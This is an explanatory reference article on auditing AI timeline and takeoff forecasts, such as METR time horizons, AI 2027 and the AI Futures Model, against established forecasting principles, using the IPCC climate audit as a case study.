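# Auditing AI timeline and takeoff forecasts against established forecasting principles

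## What are AI timeline and takeoff forecasts, and what does it mean to audit them?

An AI timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A takeoff forecast predicts how quickly AI will then go from one high level of ability to a much higher one, for instance from doing all of a company's programming to outperforming the best humans at nearly everything. Over the past five years, most timeline forecasts have moved from mid-century toward the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND.

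The single date in a headline is usually a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before it as after. The spread around that date can span decades. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival before June 2027 and a 10% chance after October 2070. Takeoff forecasts instead estimate the time between two milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland put a 30% chance on AI going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% on under three years.

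### Which milestone?

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the event it refers to. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of this 69-year gap makes sense, because automating all labor takes economic deployment as well as ability. But Sarma and colleagues report that a question's wording can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

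Recent forecasts often start with coding. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the date of what it calls an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. A harder milestone is AI that can do most paid work, which is roughly what RAND's reviewers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and a median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

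Progress toward one of these milestones does not necessarily carry over to the next. Coding is easy to train for because a computer can check automatically whether a program works, but research judgment is harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this difference in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated its best-known measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

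### Three quantities behind the dates

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lays out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs an AI agent on more than a hundred such tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

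P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

For example, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled newcomer that long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the estimate is not accurate to the minute.

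People often misread this number. It measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. It also averages over tasks, so a model doesn't have an even chance on each one. An agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks in the range of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The number mostly describes software tasks. For tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

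Forecasters care more about how fast the horizon grows than about any one model's horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the tests to measure, and METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. There is also a separate dispute about whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures AI companies published about their own internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

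Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by gains in software efficiency. Suppose a company trains its next model with four times the computing power, using new methods that reach the same ability with a third of the computation. Effective compute has gone up by a factor of twelve. Forecasters can use it to combine better chips and better methods in a single measure. However, "the same ability" has to mean the same score on some test, so any fault in the test also affects the estimate of effective compute.

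Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. At an uplift of 2, an engineer finishes in one week what used to take two. Its value is still uncertain. Lifland and colleagues set out the evidence they had in August 2026. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2.

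Uplift is also easy to confuse with the overall speed of AI progress. Making engineers and researchers faster speeds up overall progress by less, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated that for AI to double the overall pace, it would have to speed up researchers' labor by a factor of roughly 4 to 9 at first. That factor would then have to keep growing as easy discoveries ran out, to perhaps 10 by late 2026. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would achieve much more than hiring nine colleagues.

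### The forecasts under audit

The oldest forecast is Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which estimated how much effective compute it would take to train something like a human brain and gave a median of 2050. Cotra now works at METR, and Cotra's views have since changed considerably. The November 2026 essay argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. However, that calculation is conditional and doesn't replace the old median.

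Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model also starts from a compute requirement, and adds a feedback loop in which AI automates parts of AI research, so the next AI arrives sooner. With Davidson's settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than the model had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that with newer data it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

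*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, depicts superhuman coders arriving in 2027 and superintelligence later that year. A superhuman coder is a stricter milestone than an Automated Coder because the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer, on 5% of its computing budget. The scenario's date for superhuman coders was earlier than the forecasts published alongside it. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave medians of 2030 and 2028 respectively, and three professional forecasters put the milestone at 2033.

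In December 2025 the same group replaced that work with the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI speeds up its own development, which forecast superhuman coders in 2032. The forecast dates then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 when the model came out and mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026 his median was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

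The newest forecasts, dated November 10, 2026, are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The forecasters all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary, in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The largest single reason they changed their forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. From this the forecasters inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Outsiders can't check much of the basis for the change, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR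 found most informative.

The estimate at the late end of the range, 2047, comes from Grace's survey of AI researchers. One year before, the answer to the same question was 2060. When RAND's reviewers wrote in early 2026, 2047 was still the most recent estimate from a large expert survey.

Forecasting tournaments ask many participants questions and score their answers once the outcomes are known. Crowd forecasting sites and prediction markets collect estimates on questions that may stay open for decades, so they are a more natural place to look for AGI dates. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

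Leaders of AI companies tend to name earlier years. Anthropic and OpenAI have pointed to 2027 and 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says that "powerful AI" needs a sharper definition to make the prediction falsifiable and that the prediction is unlikely to come true. Anthropic's latest dated statement instead concerns the pace of progress. Cotra reports that the company's filing to go public said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI, which is a doubling of the earlier pace.

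Finally, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a skeptical view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they offer no arrival date for AGI. In keeping with this view, Kapoor said it was no surprise that models fell short on open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 results.

### Judging the procedure and judging the result

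One way to judge a forecast is to wait and compare it with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

A forecasting audit examines how the forecaster arrived at the number. The auditor takes forecasting principles one at a time and checks whether the forecaster followed each one. These principles are rules of procedure, such as "combine forecasts from different methods", that researchers have supported with comparisons of forecast accuracy. The strength of that support matters a great deal and needs its own examination. An audit can begin on the day a forecast appears, which is an advantage in a field where, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters have too few settled predictions to calibrate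 against. An audit is also possible when a forecast's conditions aren't met, and many forecasts have conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments imposed a pause in 2027, no one could say whether those dates had been right, but an auditor could still inspect the procedure as easily as before.

A sound procedure can still give a poor result. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by year's end, and Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. The 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Extending a long trend, adjusting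 it modestly and stating a range is standard forecasting practice. Yet seven weeks later a new model already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

A flawed forecast can also turn out to be right. The code behind the *AI 2027* timelines contained a bug, which Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025. The bug affected the model's estimates of how much AI would speed up progress at points along the way to a superhuman coder. In their worked example, where the speedup rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the intended formula gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. This made the model's median about nine months earlier. Anyone who read the code closely in April 2025 could have caught the mistake without knowing what would happen in 2027. If superhuman coders do arrive that year, the forecast will score well despite the bug.

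Each forecast gets one of four ratings on each principle:

- Followed: the forecaster did what the principle asks, and the published work shows it.
- Partly followed: the forecaster did so for some of the inputs, or did a weaker version of it.
- Broken: the forecaster could have done what the principle asks and did something else.
- Cannot be applied: the principle needs something that the forecast or its subject lacks. A rule for adjusting probabilities has no grip on an essay that states none.

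The ratings appear at the end of the sections on conservatism, model complexity, independence, past cases, judgment and takeoff. They are this reference's own reasoned judgments, and another auditor with the same documents might well draw the line between "partly followed" and "broken" elsewhere. The same questions apply to a forecast of 2116 as to a forecast of 2027. Adding the ratings into a total would be a mistake, because some principles are supported by far better evidence than others.

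## How far can the forecasting principles, and audits based on them, be trusted?

Researchers have studied forecasting since the 1930s. The most useful studies compare how accurately different methods forecast the same thing. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School spent much of his career collecting the results. He edited the handbook *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), which 40 forecasting researchers and 123 reviewers worked on. Each principle is advice to use a certain kind of method in a certain kind of situation.

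By 2007 the list had 140 principles, and Armstrong and Kesten Green had helped build software for auditing a forecast against them. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, counted 31 principles with strong empirical support. Others had some support, or rested on common sense or received wisdom, and the compilers kept those unless evidence contradicted them. So an auditor who uses the whole list is mostly checking for things that nobody has firmly shown to improve accuracy.

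### The Golden Rule and the numbers behind it

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, tried to derive everything from one rule, "be conservative." They first defined this narrowly, as forecasting less change when the situation is uncertain. They gave up that definition because knowledge sometimes points to a large change, which matters a great deal for AI trends. They finally defined a conservative forecast as one consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods.

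They deduced 28 guidelines from this definition before looking for evidence. They found none for seven of the guidelines, including hiding the purpose of a forecast from the forecaster, trying out different wordings of a question, and using the longest available series of data. For the rest, 102 of 105 papers reported results that agreed with the guidelines or at least showed no harm from them.

The authors express the benefit of a guideline as an error reduction:

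error reduction = 1 − (error when following the guideline ÷ error when not following it)

One study they cite used data from 2,717 gas stations to build two models of sales, then forecast sales at 3,000 other stations. A regression model missed by 58% on average, while a model that divided the stations into segments missed by 41%. Segmenting reduced the error by 29%, but a 41% miss is still large, so a large error reduction doesn't mean a forecast is accurate.

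Four of the guidelines matter especially for AI forecasts, and the evidence behind them is very uneven:

| Guideline | Papers with an error figure | Average error reduction | What researchers forecast (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine forecasts from diverse methods | 14 | 15% | US presidential elections |
| Decompose the problem into parts | 9 | 35% | Air passengers, project completion times |
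| Use structured analogies | 3 | 57% | Outcomes of conflicts, software costs |
| Modify the trend if the forecast horizon is longer than the data series | 1 | 43% | First-year sales of new medicines |

Combining forecasts has the firmest support, partly because of arithmetic. The error of the mean forecast can never be larger than the average error of the individual forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2040. If the event happens in 2034, they are off by four and six years, or five on average, while their mean of 2035 is off by only one. If it happens in 2045, they are off by fifteen and five years, or ten on average, and the mean is also off by ten. Combining therefore improves on the average error only when the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome, and even then the mean may be no more accurate than the best individual forecast.

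Decomposition means forecasting the parts of a problem separately and then adding or multiplying the forecasts. In three experiments, people estimated uncertain quantities such as the number of pieces of mail that the US Postal Service handled in a year. Estimating the components and multiplying them cut the typical error by 36%, 50% and 67%. People know something about each component of the postal system, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that decomposition may not be an option where knowledge or data are too scarce.

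The 57% for structured analogies is the largest figure in the table, and it comes from small studies. In this method, each expert lists past cases that resemble the one being forecast, rates their similarity and reports their outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from the cases rated most similar. The study of software costs covered two projects and compared two teams that remembered similar projects with five that did not. Armstrong and colleagues describe this research as in its infancy. When they surveyed forecasting experts, structured analogies were among the few guidelines that drew disagreement.

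The guideline on long horizons has even weaker support. Forecasters following it either damp the trend, so that growth slows the further ahead they look, or average the trend with trends from similar cases. The only study behind it used 13 weeks of sales data for new medicines to forecast the rest of their first year. Forecasts based on the growth of similar products had errors 43% smaller than those from a standard marketing model. This is evidence for using trends from similar cases, but the study didn't test damping.

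In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) called this guideline "too cautious", even though he co-developed the damped-trend method and thinks forecasters use it far too little. Gardner regularly forecasts how many frequent flyer miles airline customers will redeem. After mergers and policy changes, he often has less relevant history than the period he has to forecast, but still has strong reasons to expect growth. In their reply, *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) conceded that only one comparative study supported the guideline. They still found its logic compelling, since nobody should have much confidence in a 50-year forecast of dramatic change based on five years of data. METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019, so extrapolating it beyond about 2033 would fall under this guideline.

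The 20 guidelines with an error figure reduce error by 31% on average. Equivalently, breaking a guideline increases error by about 44%, the figure Green and colleagues prefer to quote. Both figures weight every guideline equally, whether one paper supports it or fourteen do. Weighting the guidelines by their number of papers lowers the average reduction to about 25%.

Ten of the 20 error figures come from a single paper each, although the authors say elsewhere that five guidelines have only one comparison. Armstrong, Green or Graefe wrote or co-wrote at least six of those ten papers. This means few outsiders have tested the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

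### Average cases and particular cases

The journal that published the Golden Rule printed four commentaries with it. In the most detailed, *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) broadly accepted the guidelines as advice for the average situation and used two counterexamples to show what can go wrong when a forecaster applies them automatically.

The first example was a comparison of several extrapolation methods on 998 monthly series from an earlier forecasting competition. One method was ARIMA, a family of models that predict a series from its own past values and past errors. On series where the ranking of the methods stayed stable over time, ARIMA was about 35% more accurate than simpler methods such as basic exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. The second example concerned the price of gasoline. The Golden Rule's advice,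 taken to its extreme, is to give all the explanatory variables equal weight instead of estimating the weights from data. Equal weighting did about as well as ordinary regression when there were only 24 months of data, and worse when there were more.

Green and colleagues replied that the damped trend, a conservative method, had beaten ARIMA in every group of series that Fildes and Petropoulos examined. This is correct, and it weakens the first counterexample. They agreed that the gasoline study, the second counterexample, was relevant, and said that including it would change the count of papers from 102–3 to 102–4. But the count doesn't address Fildes and Petropoulos's argument that the features of a problem should decide the method. A lopsided count is weak evidence about a problem unlike the ones in the papers.

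In *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* (2015), Paul Goodwin asked how far the principles should apply to forecasts expressed as probabilities or ranges. Green and colleagues agreed that this question needed research. The gap is serious for audits of AI timelines, because the evidence for the principles mostly concerns the accuracy of single-number forecasts. Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding, for instance, has a tail that runs past 2070. A guideline that improves medians might not improve that tail, or might even make it worse.

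Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, questioned the rule's scope and pointed to the importance of highly improbable events. Green and colleagues replied that a forecaster should supply expected values and confidence intervals, and that decision makers shouldn't then adjust these according to their own opinions about what unusual things might happen. This works if the intervals are good, but Green and colleagues had just agreed that nobody knew whether the Golden Rule helps to produce good intervals.

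### Simple methods against complex ones

In the same journal issue, Green and Armstrong's *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015) reviewed 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The simple method was at least as accurate as the complex one in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average.

How much this shows depends on what counts as simple. Green and Armstrong call a procedure simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, so a model can qualify even if it has many variables or took years of work. They also class combining and decomposition as simple. Rule-Based Forecasting is on the simple side of their comparisons, although it has 99 rules for up to 28 features of the data. They did the classifying themselves and published their ratings so that others could disagree. They called their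 assessments crude and didn't claim that the 27% was definitive.

Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, forecasting contests named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. Entrants forecast a large set of time series whose later values the organizers hold back. In the first contest, in 1982, the two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than the more complex ones, across 1,001 series. The advantage was 27% in the second contest and less than 1% in the third, published in 2000. Green and Armstrong suggest that entrants had learned from earlier rounds, so fewer of them submitted the complex methods that had failed badly. That may well be right, but it also means that the complex methods in the third contest were barely less accurate than the simple ones.

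Their review stops there, and some complex methods did well in later contests. The M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000 series, and the winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. Entries that relied on machine learning alone did worse than a simple average of exponential smoothing methods. In the M5 competition of 2020, which used Walmart's sales data, the leading entries used gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that few non-specialists could explain. So the claim that complexity never helps is out of date.

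This gives little support to complex models of AI progress, however. The winning methods could learn from thousands of similar series at once, and in the M5 they had to forecast only 28 days ahead. Someone modeling the arrival of superintelligence has no earlier arrivals to learn from.

### What the comparisons cover

Most of the research behind the principles deals with quantities that people measure repeatedly, such as monthly sales and annual economic output. US presidential elections appear often because they have fixed dates and clear winners. Some of the research covers less routine problems, such as corporate takeover battles, threats of war and the take-up of new government programs, but in each of these the set of possible outcomes was fairly clear.

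The evidence for the principles comes mostly from forecasts with short horizons. Forecasts in the first M competition extended to 18 months for monthly series and six years for many annual series. Some of the longest forecasts that Armstrong and colleagues describe are ten-year projections of the population of 100 counties in North Carolina, where combining several models cut the error by 39%. Fildes and Kourentzes, two forecasting researchers at Lancaster University, have noted that the 2001 handbook contains little specifically about long-range forecasting beyond a definition, and otherwise treats the general methods as applicable.

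AI forecasts differ in several ways from the forecasts used to test the principles. They often extend further into the future than the data extend into the past. The event being forecast has never happened, and people dispute what would count as its happening. Progress may also feed on itself. These differences don't show that the principles fail for AI. Averaging forecasts, for instance, can't produce a larger error than the average error of the individual forecasts, whatever the subject, because this follows from arithmetic. But the size of an accuracy gain measured on forecasts of drug sales or elections shouldn't be carried over to a forecast of AGI.

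### The climate audit

The best-known forecasting audit covered a subject with some of the same features. In 2007, Green and Armstrong audited the global warming forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate science. As far as they knew, nobody had published such an audit before. They chose the chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report that evaluates climate models. Each read the chapter, then spent about an hour rating it with the audit software, on a scale from −2 for failing to comply with a principle to +2 for complying.

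Green and Armstrong considered 127 of the 140 principles relevant to the IPCC chapter and found enough information to rate 89. They judged that the chapter violated 72 of these, 60 of them clearly. They concluded that the forecasts were scientists' opinions in mathematical form, and that claims of future warming were no more credible than claims of future cooling. With so much uncertainty, they thought forecasters should lean toward the no-change benchmark, the assumption that temperatures stay as they are.

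The total of 72 violations is less impressive than it first appears because several of the principles overlap. The chapter lost marks both for not keeping its methods simple and for not selecting simple ones. It also lost marks for not comparing track records, not examining alternative methods, not comparing reasonable methods and not comparing the forecasts that different methods generate, which are nearly the same failing. Other violations, such as not testing the client's understanding of the methods, had little to do with whether the planet would warm, but they count equally in the total.

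An auditor can't rate some principles without first taking a position on the subject. Two examples are the principles about whether something can be forecast at all and about being conservative when uncertainty is high. Green and Armstrong judged uncertainty about global temperature to be extremely high, citing writers who doubted that there was a warming trend and one who argued that carbon dioxide played at most a minor role in climate change. An auditor who accepted the mainstream account of the greenhouse effect could have used the same checklist and rated those principles the other way.

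They did have a fair complaint, which was that the IPCC had not shown that its models forecast better than simple alternatives. This can be tested, and Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, did so. They used forecasts from a model at Britain's Hadley Centre that starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean, and compared them with standard statistical methods. The table gives the average error in degrees Celsius when forecasting global temperature ten years ahead:

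| Method | 1992–2007 (16 forecasts) | 1948–2007 (60 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.202 | 0.152 |
| Damped trend | 0.195 | 0.158 |
| Linear trend | 0.088 | 0.184 |
| Climate model | 0.127 | no forecasts available |

The climate model's error was 37% smaller than that of the no-change benchmark Green and Armstrong had favored. But a simple linear trend, re-estimated as new data came in, did better than the climate model. Combining the two forecasts would have cut the remaining error by 18%, though Fildes and Kourentzes calculated this on the same data they used to fit the combination. This result slightly supports combining different methods, and it is also a criticism of the climate model, which had missed part of the trend.

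Whether extending the trend beat assuming no change depended on the period. Between 1992 and 2007, extending the trend was far more accurate, and damping it removed nearly all of that advantage. Over the whole period since 1948, which includes decades when temperatures were flat, the no-change forecast beat the linear trend. A forecaster with only the temperature record couldn't have been sure which kind of period was coming, but knowing that carbon dioxide traps heat and that emissions were rising was a reason to expect a trend.

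Fildes and Kourentzes defended climate models with reservations. They had only 16 forecasts from a single model. When they tested other climate models on temperatures at six places, the average error ten years ahead was 2.7 times the error from assuming no change. They agreed with Green and Armstrong that modelers should publish records of accuracy. But they held that a climate model needs a sound theory as well as accuracy on past data, because it has to work at levels of carbon dioxide that nobody has yet observed.

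### How the projections turned out

Some climate projections are now old enough to check directly. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections from 1970 onward with observed temperatures, from the year of publication to 2017 or the projection's end, whichever came first. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

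A climate projection can miss for two different reasons, though. The physics may be wrong, or the modelers may have fed in the wrong future emissions, which depend on economics and politics. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues worked out how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system:

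implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square meter, from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming per doubling. The researchers made the same calculation for the real world and compared the two. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The climate scientist James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, for example, overshot the observed warming because he had assumed too much forcing, but the model's response to forcing was about right.

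This test has limits. Hausfather and colleagues call a projection consistent when the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observations includes zero, so a wide interval makes consistency easier to achieve. Some of the earliest models also got the temperature right through errors that canceled out. They ignored the time it takes to heat the oceans, which made them too sensitive, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The 2007 report that Green and Armstrong audited isn't among the 17, because the ten years after it were too short to separate a trend from natural variation. The study therefore doesn't show that the audited forecasts were right, but it does show that climate models as a class had predicted warming well for decades. That is very hard to reconcile with the view that a forecast of warming was no more credible than a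 forecast of cooling.

The audit went wrong partly because it omitted three principles on which a model built from physics would be expected to do best: match the model to the underlying phenomena, and use theory and expertise to set the direction and the size of each effect. These were among the 38 relevant principles that Green and Armstrong didn't rate, for lack of information. The audit's score therefore reflected dozens of procedural faults but not the main reason to believe the forecast. Good causal knowledge can outweigh a poor score on a checklist, and a score that omits it can be badly misleading.

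Another, simpler error is to conclude that we should expect no change because a forecast failed an audit. A failed audit removes a reason for confidence in the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false, or whether it is too high or too low. The no-change forecast needs its own support. For example, finding that a forecast of AGI in 2028 came from a poor procedure weakens the case for 2028 without strengthening the case for 2060.

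The climate case should only partly reassure AI forecasters, however. Physicists had worked out how carbon dioxide absorbs heat long before anyone built a climate model. No comparable theory connects computing power to the automation of research, and important inputs such as coding uplift still rest on surveys and personal estimates. The more useful lesson for AI may be to separate errors in a model's inputs from errors in its mechanism. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives an earlier date for AGI with newer data than it did at first. Someone could check, much as Hausfather and colleagues did, whether the original model was wrong about how AI progress works or only about how fast its inputs would grow.

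### Who does the rating

Green and Armstrong's average ratings of the IPCC chapter were close before they compared notes (−1.37 and −1.35), but they could easily have made the same mistakes. Both had helped develop the audit software, they had worked together for years, and they held similar views about climate forecasts. They knew that independent raters would be better and had invited other experts to do their own audits, but nobody had done one by the time they published.

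Armstrong and colleagues later recommended asking at least two people to apply the checklist independently, choosing people who are likely to be unbiased, and having them sign a statement that they have no biases on the matter. Such people are scarce for AI forecasts, because many of those who can follow the models in detail have published their own predicted dates or work for a company with a stake in the answer. Outsiders have less of a stake but may miss a flaw in the code. An auditor can always publish a rating for each principle along with the evidence for it, so that a reader who disagrees with one rating can change it and see how the result changes.

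## What is a conservative forecast when the trend is exponential?

People use the word "conservative" for at least four different forecasts of a growing quantity. Suppose the best AI models have a time horizon of 40 hours, and that it has been doubling every 3.6 months. A forecaster who wants to be conservative could predict:

- No change: the horizon stays at 40 hours.
- A damped trend: the horizon keeps growing, but more slowly each month.
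- A continued exponential trend: the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.
- Wide uncertainty: the forecaster picks any of these as the central forecast and gives a range broad enough to include the others.

After two years, the no-change forecast is still 40 hours. If growth shrinks by 5% a month, the damped trend gives about 530 hours. The continued trend gives about 4,100 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

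Armstrong and colleagues' Golden Rule doesn't use "conservative" in the narrow sense of predicting less change. They give the example of a company with a small share of the baked-bean market that cuts its price by 20%. Forecasting unchanged sales wouldn't be conservative, because it would ignore what is known about how shoppers respond to prices.

AI forecasters still mostly use the narrow meaning. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that an exponential extrapolation of how much AI speeds up research labor might be "too conservative", meaning it might predict too little growth. Under the Golden Rule, predicting too little growth can't make a forecast too conservative, because a forecast that ignores good evidence that growth will speed up isn't conservative.

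### METR's latest figures

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, in which recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Fifteen months earlier, GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen as newer models have come out:

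| Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to November 2025 | 80% | 6.8 months | *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* |
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 50% | 6.9 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2024 | 50% | 6.1 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 50% | 4.4 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | not stated | 3.6 months | Faisal |

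*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the first estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. The next three are from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), converted here from days.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the recorded human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would move the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler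 couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

Time horizon measurements are weakest at the top of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that an expert supplied 29% of the human times in METR's previous set of 228 tasks, because METR had no valid timings for them. According to Faisal, most of the times in the new set are estimates. When Cotra wrote in March 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

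### Applying the guidelines on extrapolation

One guideline is to use the longest series of valid and relevant data. The main disagreement here is whether the early data are still relevant. The seven-month doubling time comes from treating everything since 2019 as one trend, while the doubling time near four months comes from treating the years since 2024 as a new one. Armstrong and colleagues distrust claims that the present is unlike the past and say that forecasters should demand evidence for them.

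Around 2024, AI companies began using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. METR suggested in 2025 that this might explain the faster growth, but warned that the gain might happen only once. The faster growth has now continued for nearly three years, which makes a one-time gain less likely. A forecaster whose central estimate is still a seven-month doubling time gives a lot of weight to models that nobody uses anymore.

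The guideline on long horizons affects forecasts based on the full series only for dates after about 2033. But the fast trend began in 2024, so a forecaster who relies on it should start modifying it for dates after about 2029.

Forecasters should also modify a trend that conflicts with known causes. In the one paper that measured the effect, this reduced error by 31%. For AI, two important causes push in opposite directions: growth in computing power may slow, and AI may speed up AI research.

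Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what the first of these would do. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. It follows that the two growth rates are proportional:

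future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, growth in AI time horizons halves too. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and they reach the same horizon at 80% success seven years later than on the simple trend.

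As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, though they leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The paper doesn't treat this result as decisive. The paper's model also assumes that research labor doesn't limit progress, so it excludes any speedup from AI doing research.

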